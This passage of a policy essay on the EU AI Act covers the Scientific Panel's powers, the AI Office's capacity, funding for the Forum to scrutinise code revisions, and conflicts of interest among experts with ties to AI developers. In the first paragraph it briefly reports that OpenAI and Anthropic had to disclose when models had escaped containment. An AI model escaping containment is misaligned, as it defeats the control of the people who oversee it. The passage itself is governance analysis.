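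The Scientific Panel has more influence. It can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the Commission then decides whether to investigate. The panel can also affect what companies have to answer. After its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies had to say when models had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. At its November meeting, the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for future work, according to the European Commission. But the panel advises on science and has no mandate to represent the people a weaker code would leave exposed.

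Both bodies depend on the AI Office's staff to turn their advice into decisions. In 2025 the office had more than 125 employees, but they also covered research funding, innovation policy and robotics. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

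The Commission could give the Forum a stronger role without a new law. It could promise to show the Forum every proposed change to the code and publish a reasoned reply to each objection within 30 days. It could also let the Forum send a disputed "clarification" through the slower procedure for changes that loosen the code. These measures would replace some of the pressure that a right to sue provides in the enforcement game.

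Members would need money to use such powers. At the earlier figure of €50,000 per revision, analysing 20 revisions a year would cost €1 million. If the code's 22 full and partial signatories split this equally, each would pay about €45,000, which is trivial for Google but not for a start-up, so the fee should rise with a company's size. California's experience suggests that the AI Office should not decide which of its critics get the money. A committee of the European Parliament could award it every two years, which would also let rival groups compete for it regularly.

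### Experts who have worked for developers

Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a developer or accepted its money. The AI Act requires members of the Scientific Panel to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of interests. But "independent" could be read as excluding only a provider's current employees, or also anyone who has received a research grant, free computing time or shares from one.

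Suppose 30 people in Europe know how to test a model for biological risk, and 20 of them have had ties to a developer. A panel that needs 12 such experts would have only 10 to choose from if it excluded those 20. A two-year waiting period would let some of them join, but testing methods change so fast that much of their knowledge might be out of date. The panel might then depend on developers to explain current methods, which is worse than relying on experts who once had ties, because developers' employees have a stronger interest in the answer.

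IARC's approach suits this problem better than excluding experts with industry ties completely. Those experts could explain how a test works and point out mistakes in a draft, while people without recent ties wrote the text and voted. Given Pham-Kanter's findings, the strictest limits should apply to people who depend on a single developer, especially former employees who still own its shares. An invited expert could still influence the discussion by choosing which problems to mention, so the panel should ask at least one independent expert to respond in writing.

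Public interest groups also have ties to industry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic. The institute still gave Anthropic only a C+ in its index in December 2025, so a tie does not prove favouritism. But the same disclosure rules should apply to charities and their donors.

Rules about money can't remove the influence of shared assumptions. Moss and Carpenter describe how an industry can capture a regulator indirectly, through the profession that supplies the regulator's experts. An academic who has never taken money from a developer may still have learned from developers' papers what counts as a good safety test. They cite Nolan McCarty's proposal that agencies in complex fields create training and careers that depend less on the industry. The AI Office could train its own model testers and pay them enough to stay, but building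 that expertise would take years, and developers would keep trying to hire the best testers.
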